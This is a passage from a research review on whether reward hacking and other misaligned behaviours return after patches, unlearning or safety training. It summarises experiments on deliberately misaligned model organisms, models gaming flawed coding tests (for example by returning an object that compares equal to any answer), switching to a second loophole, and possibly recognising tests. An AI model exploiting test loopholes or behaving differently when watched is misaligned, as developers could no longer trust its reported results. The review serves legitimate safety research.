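The model now answers every question correctly. It held no information about the data, but it learned the task in one step because the input already contained the answer in a usable form.

Adding a second weight, so that the output is a × b × x, shows how much the speed can vary. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model again outputs 0 for every input and learns the task in one step. With a = 0 and b = 0, it gives exactly the same outputs, so no test of the outputs could tell the two models apart. But each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the second model.

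Information can also survive without speeding up relearning. In another of their examples, a model has a single number that starts at 0. One harmful example, labeled +1 or −1, moves it a tenth of the way toward that label. Each harmless example then shrinks the number by 10%. After 50 harmless examples, the number is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still matches the harmful label, but relearning that label takes practically as long as it would from 0.

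Rosati and colleagues found similar effects in real networks. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to recognize two categories of news, then made it unlearn them while keeping two others. Relearning took 252 steps on average, compared with only 75 for a model that had never trained on any of the categories. The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model was much worse at the two categories the unlearned model had kept.

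They then rescaled one of the unlearned models. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compute attention between words by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. They multiplied all the queries by 32 and divided all the keys by 32, which changes the size of the gradients but leaves every product, and therefore every output, unchanged. Relearning then took 25 steps instead of 280, although this was a single run.

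Rescaling also obscured the effect of filtering training data. Rosati and colleagues took two versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained without most of the hazardous biology in the original data, and fine-tuned both on biology questions. The unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 updates, and the filtered model after 150. Rescaling reduced the filtered model's total to 125 updates, and a different rescaling increased the unfiltered model's to 225.

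Their data don't fully support their conclusion that the filtered model's apparent resistance was an artifact of how its weights were scaled. On new questions, the unfiltered model ended at 60.0%, compared with 54.0% for the filtered model at its faster scale. They also did not try to speed up the unfiltered model. And they used plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use optimizers that adjust the size of each step and may react differently to rescaling. They are still right mathematically that information content alone cannot guarantee slow relearning.

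### From facts to habits

Relearning speed therefore depends on the model's scaling, any damage to the model and the difficulty of the task, as well as on leftover probability and context. The rescaled BERT-Tiny relearned in a third of the steps that the untrained model needed, even though rescaling had added no memory. Lee and colleagues compared two distilled students with the same starting accuracy, which rules out leftover probability as the explanation for a gap in relearning speed, but not a difference in scale. A comparison is more convincing if the gap persists across several optimizers and learning rates.

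Recovering a specific fact by training on data that do not contain it is much stronger evidence, because rescaling could not give a model the name of an invented author. If an unlearned model produces that name after training on other authors, and the control never does, the name must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

Researchers can rarely test habits this cleanly. Unlike an arbitrary name, an exploit can be discovered by trial and error, even by an agent that has never used it. A control would therefore also learn the exploit once the loophole reopened, and researchers would have to compare how quickly the two learn it, with the problems that involves. A habit may also take very little training to restore, because an agent that learns "look for the published fix first" can apply that rule to every task, whereas a model has to learn 200 authors' names one by one.

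Unlearning also differs from patching in that it tries to remove knowledge. A patched coding agent should still know how to read a Git history and only stop using that knowledge to copy answers, so even a completely successful patch leaves it able to carry out the exploit.

A patch also works differently from most unlearning methods. Gradient ascent and NPO train the model directly against the text to be removed. When a patch makes an exploit impossible, the agent mostly learns to do something else in the same situation, which is closer to refusal training. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, refusal training suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but a few steps of fine-tuning on similar sentences restored nearly all of them. If patching does resemble refusal training, patched habits may return more easily than the average result for unlearned facts suggests.

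## Does a trained-out behavior return with further training?

Several studies have run relearning tests on behaviors as well as facts. The closest to the question about patches is *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They trained two bad behaviors into language models, trained the behaviors out with several methods, and then tried to bring them back.

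### The two behaviors

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. The first one follows planted hints. To make it, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions. In 80% of them, a note before the question, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of grading code, named a wrong option as the answer. In the example answers, the model reasons normally, mentions the note partway through, carries on as if it were solving the problem, and then gives the planted answer.

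The exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model switches to the planted answer when the hint is present, counting only questions it gets right without the hint. The original model already had a rate of 26.1%, and training raised it to 70.3%.

The second model organism is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. It gave harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

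### The treatments

For the hint-following organism, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 1,000 new questions that still contained misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of hint-following answers while training continued on questions without hints. GRPO sampled four attempts at each hinted question and gave +1 for the right answer, −1 for the one the hint suggested and −0.2 for any other.

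The GRPO treatment resembles a patch that leaves an exploit possible but unrewarded, because the hint stays in the prompt but following it is not rewarded. Strictly, it is closer to a penalty, since the planted answer receives a lower reward than an ordinary mistake. It differs from a real patch because the model had learned the behavior from examples, not from reward, and He and colleagues also used examples to bring it back.

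GRPO gives a model that already behaves well most of the time little practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), He and colleagues' method, adds that practice. It first collects bad answers from the untreated organism, then cuts them off at random points during training and has the model continue them. For each question, the model makes four attempts from scratch and four continuations of each of two unfinished bad answers. PEARL scores only the part the model has just written and compares it only with other continuations from the same point.

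Another treatment, Prefix-SFT, uses the same unfinished answers without reinforcement learning. It adds a fixed sentence rejecting the bad answer, then a good answer, and trains the model to imitate both additions.

### Retraining the hint-following model

He et al. then fine-tuned the treated models on the original bad examples. The table shows the exploit rate for GPT-OSS-20B, which was 70.3% before treatment.

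| Treatment | After treatment | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

All four treatments lowered the rate well below the original 26.1%, but after retraining on 2,000 bad examples, only the PEARL model was still below 26.1%. Gradient ascent did much worse, with a rate of 44.7% before any retraining. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent lowered the rate to 0.6%, but only by ruining the model's accuracy on hinted questions, which fell to 0.7%.

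These figures cannot show whether the models relearned the behavior faster than they first learned it. Testing that would require training the original model on the same doses, and He and colleagues report figures for that control only for the second organism. The first training is a poor substitute because it used about 188 small updates, while the 2,000-example dose used about 16 larger ones.

PEARL's advantage may also come entirely from its lower starting point. By the earlier formula for supervised learning, a model that started at 2.0% and relearned at the same speed as the SFT-treated model would reach about 19% after 2,000 examples, and the PEARL model reached 21.8%. This calculation is rough because the exploit rate counts questions, not repeated attempts at one question. PEARL also used three times as many attempts per question as GRPO. After 2,000 bad examples, GRPO's rate was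 36.3% when it had used four attempts per question and over 20% when it had used eight, so some of PEARL's benefit probably comes from the extra attempts.

On Qwen3-4B, the effect of SFT outlasted that of PEARL. The PEARL model followed hints less often right after treatment (1.6%, compared with 3.9% for the SFT model), but both rates were about 7.5% after training on 500 bad examples. After 2,000, the SFT model followed hints much less often than the PEARL model. He and colleagues suggest that SFT benefits from examples aimed directly at the hint, but this does not explain why PEARL did better on GPT-OSS-20B, which received the same kind of examples.

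### Ordinary training on reasoning

Developers are more likely to continue training a model on useful tasks than on its old bad examples. He and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the treated models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

| Model and treatment | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% |
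| GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, PEARL | 1.6% | 4.0% |

In GPT-OSS-20B, further training roughly doubled the rate of hint-following after every treatment, although the new data contained no planted hints. Some of the trained habit may have come back, or the model may have drifted toward the original model's weaker tendency to follow hints. Applying only the treatment to the original model and then retraining it would help distinguish these explanations.

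The most surprising result is for Qwen3-4B treated with GRPO. The treatment had failed, probably because all four attempts at a question often followed the hint, which left GRPO with nothing to compare. Further training on ordinary reasoning examples then removed most of the behavior, although the examples didn't target it. Further training can therefore weaken an unwanted behavior as well as revive it, and reasoning data are a poor test of whether a treatment lasts in a model where they reduce the behavior anyway.

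The broadly misaligned model organism did not relapse under this kind of training. In the version treated with SFT, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9% during the training.

### Retraining the broadly misaligned model

The second organism has no hint that a treatment could target, so He and colleagues used 500 examples of safe, helpful advice written by Claude Opus 4.6. For GRPO and PEARL, the reward was another model's rating of each answer. They then retrained the treated models on the insecure code. This time they also trained the original model, which had never been misaligned, on the same doses, as a control for savings, which is relearning that is faster than the first learning.

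The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. In these runs, GRPO and PEARL each followed a short round of SFT.

| Model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (control) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| SFT on safe advice | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
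| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Every treated model in the table became misaligned more slowly than the control, which is the opposite of savings. Even after 18,000 examples, the PEARL model gave about as few misaligned answers as the original model did before any training on insecure code. Three other judge models ranked the control, SFT, GRPO and PEARL models in the same order at that dose. On 48 new questions, 2.0% of the PEARL model's answers were misaligned, compared with 10.4% of the SFT model's.

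However, the control had not received the safety training. The comparison therefore combines the effect of the earlier bad training, which might speed up relearning, with the effect of the safety training, which should slow it down. A trace of the old behavior could remain even if the safety training's effect outweighs it. A better control would be the original model given the same safety training without first becoming misaligned.

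Much of the protection came from reinforcement learning in general. GRPO without the initial round of SFT, and with as many attempts per question as PEARL, ended at only 1.5% after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% for PEARL.

He and colleagues think that PEARL worked better on the broad behavior because practice from many bad starting points covers many ways of misbehaving. Following a hint is a simpler link between a cue and an answer, which enough examples can restore. The two retraining tests also differ in how directly they teach the measured behavior. The hint examples demonstrate the same behavior the test counts. The insecure code contains no harmful advice about boredom or money, so the misalignment has to spread from code to conversation before the test can detect it. The safety training, by contrast, used advice much like the answers being tested. The results show that this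 spread became much weaker, but they don't show that the models became slower to relearn how to write insecure code.

### Why similar scores can hide different durability

Right after treatment, the Prefix-SFT model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time and the PEARL model 1.0%. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 12.5% and 1.7%. A low score right after treatment is also easy to achieve. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 kinds of aligned data on misaligned models, and most reduced broad misalignment to a low level, regardless of the kind of data that had caused it.

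He and colleagues argue that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer, so if retraining makes a bad opening more likely again, the rest of the bad answer follows. PEARL teaches the model to recover after such an opening. Prefix-SFT also used bad openings, but its effect lasted only slightly longer than that of ordinary SFT, so seeing them is evidently not enough. It may matter that PEARL's model has to work out how to recover, whereas Prefix-SFT supplies a stock sentence to imitate.

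*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a different explanation. Two models can misbehave equally rarely but give different bad answers when they do. In the paper's equations, the speed at which fine-tuning changes the share of good answers contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the two-action calculation. It also depends on whether the new training data look more like the model's good answers or its bad ones. If earlier training has made a model's rare bad answers resemble the bad training data, another round of that data will raise their probability faster.

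Huang and colleagues fine-tuned small models toward a behavior for different lengths of time, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. Models trained longer the first time relearned the behavior faster. This was true of safe behavior, emergent misalignment, and writing positive or negative film reviews.

This result supports savings more strongly than He and colleagues' experiment counts against it. The models started the last stage with similar scores, so differences in how often they already misbehaved cannot easily explain the result. All of the models had also gone through a reversal, which partly separates the effect of the first training from that of the treatment. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely the hidden bad answers resembled the training data, so their explanation is less certain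 than the effect itself.

### Repeated rounds of good and bad training

A repair can also seem durable because of an accident in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. The realigned model seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again. The safe advice still repaired the model at first, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, but the repair no longer lasted. The safe advice in He and colleagues' experiment averaged about 300 words and followed a consistent structure, so their test is worth repeating with more varied answers.

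More rounds do not necessarily make relapse stronger. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Llama 3.1 went through five rounds of misalignment and repair. With most of the data, each round of bad training had less effect than the last, and each repair was less complete, until the model stabilized. With one widely used safety data set, the first repair lowered a score for unsafe behavior from 0.74 to 0.63, but in later rounds the score stayed near 0.77. These scores measure how far each round moved the model, not how fast, so they do not contradict Huang and colleagues' result.

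### Correcting a reward and then reopening the loophole

Unlike these experiments, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, removed a behavior that the model had learned from reward and then rewarded it again. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. For example, a solution could return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. After 164 training steps, at least a quarter of the model's attempts were hacks in two consecutive checks for the first time.

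At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers switched to a reward based on complete tests without the loopholes. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and the model was hacking regularly again within 22 steps, about 7.5 times faster than the first time.

This is the most worrying result for developers, because the correction seemed to work almost immediately and a mistake in a later environment could have undone it almost as quickly. It is weaker evidence that the old habit had survived in hidden form, because a higher starting hack rate can also make hacking return faster. In the two-action calculation, which assumes that earlier training affects a model only through its current hack rate, a model starting at 0.4% would take about 7.5 times as long to reach 25% as one starting at 3%. Beigi and colleagues had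 no control model that started from the same hack rate.

Beigi and colleagues offer other evidence that something remained after the corrected training. At each stage, they showed the model solutions that cheated and asked whether these solved the task, whether the tests would accept them, and why. The share of solutions the model analyzed well on all three points stayed at around 73% during the corrected training. When they used random rewards instead, the share fell from 74% to about 15% in 70 steps. However, a model can recognize how a program could fool a test without being inclined to write one. They restored the flawed reward only after the corrected training, so it is unknown whether a model that had lost this ability would relapse more slowly.

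## How far the animal comparison holds, and how to test a patch

Beigi and colleagues' coding model was hacking regularly again within 22 steps of the loophole reopening, much as a rat quickly resumes an extinguished response when food returns. Manahan-Vaughan, Wolf and Güntürkün (2016), in *Extinction Learning from a Mechanistic and Systems Perspective*, introduce studies of extinction in snails, mice, rats, pigeons and people. Since it occurs in such different nervous systems, it is reasonable to look for something similar in artificial networks. But *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists the fast return of extinguished behavior among the features of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train. Animals also often learn a new rule in a couple of trials, and they keep exploring other options while the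 rules are stable.

We can learn little about how similar animals and models are from the fast return of a behavior alone, since even the two-action agent can relearn quickly. The other relapse effects are more informative.

### What each relapse effect would mean for a model

A model's weights change during training but are usually fixed after deployment, and some of the effects have a counterpart in only one of these cases.

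| Effect in animals | With fixed weights | During further training |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | More exploit attempts after a change of prompt, tools or task | The same, when training moves to a new context |
| Reinstatement | More attempts after the model sees an exploit succeed | No effect from unearned reward alone |
| Spontaneous recovery | None | The exploit returns while the model trains on something else |
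| Resurgence | More attempts when honest solutions keep failing | More attempts when honest work stops earning reward, although the exploit earns none either |

Renewal has the closest counterpart in models, because a model's context is everything in its input. The change of context can be as small as removing the cheating instructions from the prompt, as in *Countdown-Code*.

Reinstatement is a looser match, because a language model can't notice a free reward the way a rat notices a shock. Free reward also has no effect in GRPO, because giving every attempt in a group the same bonus raises the group's average equally and leaves every advantage unchanged. The nearest counterpart is a visible success, such as an accepted cheat recorded in a log. Vaid's agents and Roth and colleagues' Wordle players cheated more after such a success, but they hadn't first been trained to stop cheating in either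 study.

A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same input after a year of use as on its first day. A later date in the prompt might change the output, but that would be renewal. The nearest equivalent to spontaneous recovery is a behavior that returns during further training on something unrelated. Siddiqui and colleagues used the term in this sense, and the rise in hint-following that He and colleagues saw after training on reasoning could be another example. In both cases the cause is a change in the weights, so the effect should depend on the amount of training rather than the length of the delay.

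Resurgence can test whether models resemble animals more than they resemble the two-action agent. Suppose the exploit stays unrewarded and the tasks become too hard to solve honestly. Both actions then get the same reward, so the calculation predicts that the exploit rate will stay the same. A rat in this position goes back to the old lever. If the agent also attempted the exploit more often, the cause would have to be something the calculation leaves out. The test should omit any KL penalty toward a model that used the exploit, because that could also raise the rate. Wu and Tang's models returned to overwriting the tests sooner when honest work earned less reward, but the exploit was still rewarded, so the calculation already explains that result.

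### Simulated extinction and renewal

Artificial agents can show renewal. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a T-shaped maze using camera images. For 300 trials under red light, the left arm earned much more reward than the right. For the next 300, under white light, both arms earned the same, and the robot gradually lost its preference. When the red light returned without the extra reward, the robot chose the left arm 59% more often than at the end of the white-light trials. Renewal was weaker under a new color, especially one less like the original red.

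The network received no label identifying its context. It was trained with experience replay, in which the agent stores its past steps and keeps training on random samples of them. When the store held 5,000 steps, training under white light also included old, well-rewarded steps under red light, so the network had to learn to tell the two contexts apart. When the store held only 150, the old steps soon dropped out. The robot then lost its preference faster, and the preference did not return under red light, because the new learning had overwritten the old.

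Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found the same dependence in a more detailed maze. With replay, renewal appeared even when the two lights differed only slightly, but not when they were identical. When the agent could train only on its last five trials, renewal did not appear even when the lights differed most.

GRPO normally trains on attempts the current model has just made, so a patched agent doesn't revisit its old successes. In this respect it resembles the agents without replay, whose old learning disappeared. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for this comparison. In that study, language models trained on mathematics and programming with GRPO alone lost more of what they had learned, without recovering it, than models that also used replay.

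Developers can accidentally recreate the effect of replay, though, if they patch some environments and leave similar ones open. The agent keeps earning reward for the exploit in the open ones, so training pushes it to distinguish the two kinds. Context dependence can also arise without replay. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and only afterward on good conversations, and a coding prompt still brought back a few misaligned answers. Language models are also vastly larger than these maze networks, so new training may not have to overwrite as much old learning.

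Other simulations make stronger assumptions. One is ConFER, a model of the brain's fear circuit described in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024). In this model, links between a warning signal and a shock form quickly and never fade, while links to a place form slowly and decay. Extinction changes only the link from the place to a separate safety memory, so fear returns when the simulated animal leaves that place or waits 21 days. This matches animal data well, but it can't show that a network would preserve its old learning, because ConFER has no mechanism for losing that learning.

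ConFER also predicts that less fear returns when the signal is paired with a reward than when the shock is just omitted, because the reward changes the signal's own links. After 21 simulated days, less than half as much fear returns. The equivalent patch would reward honest solutions on tasks where the exploit is still visibly available, instead of only removing the opportunity. The prediction about fear follows from the model's assumptions, and Rajagopal and Polk present it as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

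*Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) reproduces extinction and faster relearning in a network whose neurons feed back into one another. The network has a built-in surprise signal that speeds up learning when an outcome differs from its prediction. GRPO does something roughly similar when it scales up rare successes.

### A card that stopped paying and then paid again

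Updates to a video game are a more realistic test of what later training overwrites. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, trained an agent on the card game *Slay the Spire 2* and followed it through two real updates, whose individual changes they could reverse. Before the first update, the agent took a card called Forgotten Ritual three out of four times the game offered it. The update made the card useful only in combination with others. Within about 35 million decisions, the agent was taking the card half as often, and it soon stopped taking it altogether.

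The researchers then restored the card's original rule. Before any further training, the game offered the card 156 times and the agent never took it. With training, the agent needed 400 to 500 million decisions to recover about half its former interest in the card, 11 to 14 times as many as it had taken to lose half. It left the card alone for the first 200 million decisions, and its interest began to recover only because the game occasionally put a copy in the agent's hand.

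The two-action calculation gives the same ratio if the chance of taking the card had fallen to just over 1% and the restored rule favored the card as strongly as the update had discouraged it. Wang and colleagues compared the speed of recovery with how quickly the agent abandoned the card, not with how quickly it first learned to take it, so the slow recovery is not evidence against savings. The agent recognizes cards by name and attributes, so it may have had no visible sign that the rule had changed back. If so, the result fits the simulations in which identical contexts led to overwriting.

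The agent kept its other skills. After adapting to the first update, it played the old version as well as an agent trained only on that version. Almost all the damage from that update came from the one card. The second update changed 40 cards used by one character, whose win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 percentage points it had lost, no faster than it had first learned to play the character.

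The Forgotten Ritual result suggests that an agent that has almost completely stopped trying an exploit may take a long time to find it again, even if the loophole reopens. This is encouraging for developers, although Forgotten Ritual was a legitimate choice, not an exploit. Beigi and colleagues' model was still hacking in 3% of attempts, which gave training much more to reinforce.

### More varied contexts, and tests that a model may recognize

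The rats in most renewal experiments knew two or three chambers. Zarov and colleagues' model learned from a huge range of text and then trained in 147 environments. This variety could make an exploit more persistent if the agent encountered the open loophole in more settings than the patch, or less persistent if the reverse was true.

A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, because it can't tell whether the word, the park, the trainer or the treat mattered. Trainers therefore practice the command in different places, with different people and distractions, and sometimes without a treat. For a patch, this means varying the prompts, tools and tasks while the agent learns not to use the exploit. The agent might also learn too broad a lesson and never read a project's history, so training should include similar tasks in which reading the history is legitimate.

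Unlike rats, models may also recognize that they are being tested. Researchers could check how likely this is by asking another model to pick out the test tasks from a mix of test and real tasks. If it can't, the test tasks probably contain few cues that the tested agent could use.

Models are much better subjects than rats in one respect. Researchers can copy a trained model exactly and give each copy a different patch, so the copies differ only in the patch they received.

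### A direct test of a patch

The environment in *Steering RL Training* would suit this test because a 4-billion-parameter model learned the `run_tests()` exploit there within 200 steps. The experiment needs three groups.

| Group | First 200 steps | Next 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | Loophole open | Loophole patched |
| Never exploited | Loophole closed | Loophole patched |
| Equal extra training | Loophole open | Unrelated tasks with no test function |

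The never-exploited control shows how often a model tries the exploit, and how fast it learns it, after the same amount of training. The third group shows how much of the exploit would have faded without a patch. This can be a lot. In one of He and colleagues' models, ordinary reasoning data removed most of the hint-following.

Researchers would divide the patched group by type of patch. The first type would make the exploit impossible by having the environment ignore any test function the model writes. The second would leave the exploit unrewarded by running the model's function but withholding the points for passing. The third would penalize the exploit by also deducting enough points that it scores lower than an honest failure.

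They would then freeze the weights and count attempted exploits as well as successful ones in the original environment, the patched one and several new ones, such as a different set of problems or a command-line tool. They would also test for resurgence by giving the model problems it can't solve, and for reinstatement by showing it a log of an accepted exploit. Deng and colleagues measured their models' starting rates with 1,024 attempts per problem, and these tests would need similar numbers. To show with 95% confidence that the exploit rate is below the original model's 0.09%, researchers would need about 3,300 attempts with no exploits.

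The last step is to reopen the loophole, resume training and count the steps until the exploit returns. The count should start when each model reaches the same exploit rate, because leftover probability would otherwise distort the comparison. In the two-action calculation, a model that starts at 1% needs 83 units of training to reach 5%, and one that starts at 0.09% needs about 1,100. Both then need 25 units to go from 5% to 50%. If the patched model goes from 5% to 50% faster than the control, leftover probability no longer easily explains the difference. Researchers should still compare rates on each problem, because an average of 5% could mean occasional hacks on every problem or constant hacking on one problem in twenty.

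Each group needs several training runs because a single trained model could be as unrepresentative as a single pigeon. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures* reports that renewal came and went in individual pigeons and faded over repeated sessions.

### What each view predicts

The calculation with common and specific weights gives approximate numbers. Suppose the exploit rate starts at 0.09% everywhere. The agent trains in the original environment until it uses the exploit 79% of the time, and half of the change in its score comes from the common weight. This raises its exploit rate in any new context to 5.5%. The developers then add a patch and train the agent until its rate in the patched environment is back to 0.09%.

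If the agent can detect the patch and training changes only the weight specific to the patched environment, the patch suppresses the exploit without erasing it. If the patched environment looks exactly like the original to the agent, training reverses both weights and erases the exploit.

| Measurement | Suppression | Erasure | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploit in the patched environment | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
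| First exploit in the original environment, weights fixed | 79% | 0.09% | No prediction |
| First exploit in a new context, weights fixed | 5.5% | 0.09% | No prediction |
| Relearning from 5% to 50% | Faster than the control | Same as the control | No prediction |
| A second exploit that stays open | No prediction | No prediction | Spreads after the patch |
| Gradual closure instead of abrupt | Less of the first exploit returns | No difference | The second exploit spreads later |

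A mixed result is likely. If the correction is split evenly between the common weight and the specific one, the rate of the unwanted behavior is 32% in the original environment and 0.7% in a new context. This matches the pattern in rats, where ABA renewal (return in the original context) is strong and ABC renewal (return in a new context) is weak. The order of the rates matters more than their exact values, which depend on the assumed overlap.

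The relearning test should use an environment that still looks patched, because the treated model and the control start with similar exploit rates there. In the original environment, a model that has only suppressed the exploit would resume it immediately and have nothing to relearn.

Under suppression, the prediction for gradual closure comes from latent-cause theory, in which small changes revise an old memory and abrupt changes create a new one. Under redirection, the first exploit keeps yielding reward for longer when it is closed gradually, so a second exploit has less of an advantage over the agent's average reward.

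Under GRPO's usual scaling, lowering the exploit's reward in steps would change little until the exploit earned no more than an honest failure. In a group of eight exploits and eight honest failures, for example, each exploit gets an advantage of +1 whether it earned 3 points more than a failure or 0.3. To close the exploit gradually, researchers could instead reduce the share of tasks on which it works, from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally none. But if the patch is visible, this mixture would teach the agent to tell open tasks from patched ones, as replay did in the mazes, and could make renewal stronger. Kennedy and colleagues' rats also relapsed more after gradual extinction when it took place in a different chamber. The experiment should therefore test gradual closure both with and without a visible sign of the patch.

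To test for redirection, the environment needs a second loophole that stays open. Deng and colleagues built a suitable one for the same kind of problems. They prompt the model for minimal code and check it only against the examples in the problem statement. If the patched model finds this loophole sooner than the never-exploited control, it has probably kept a general tendency to look for exploits. If both find it equally fast, the reward is enough to explain the behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* found that penalties can lead a model to a second exploit even if training never rewarded the first, so the test needs this control.

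### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to include all of these groups and tests. Beigi and colleagues' comes closest. They corrected the reward and then restored the flawed one. They also made three more copies of the model at the same stage and closed a different pair of the three loopholes in each. Sixty steps later, the copies used the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of attempts, and it accounted for 85% to 91% of their hacks. This is good evidence of redirection, but the study had no control model that had never exploited a loophole, so it does not show whether the earlier hacking made the switch faster.

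Their study also suggests a way to look for traces in the weights. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and reasoning about exploits. Removing these patterns lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Researchers could measure the same patterns in a patched model and its control. A difference would show that a trace remained. It would not show that the trace makes the exploit more likely to return, because a model could also use these patterns to check honest work.

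Other studies supply other parts of the design. Huang and colleagues started relearning from similar scores, and He and colleagues included a control that had never learned the bad behavior, but in neither study did the behavior come from an exploited reward. Wang and colleagues checked that long training had not made their network slower to learn. A network that had trained on 3.5 billion decisions adapted to the first update as fast as a fresh network trained to copy its behavior. A test of patches needs a similar check, because a model that relearns an exploit slowly may have become slower to learn anything.
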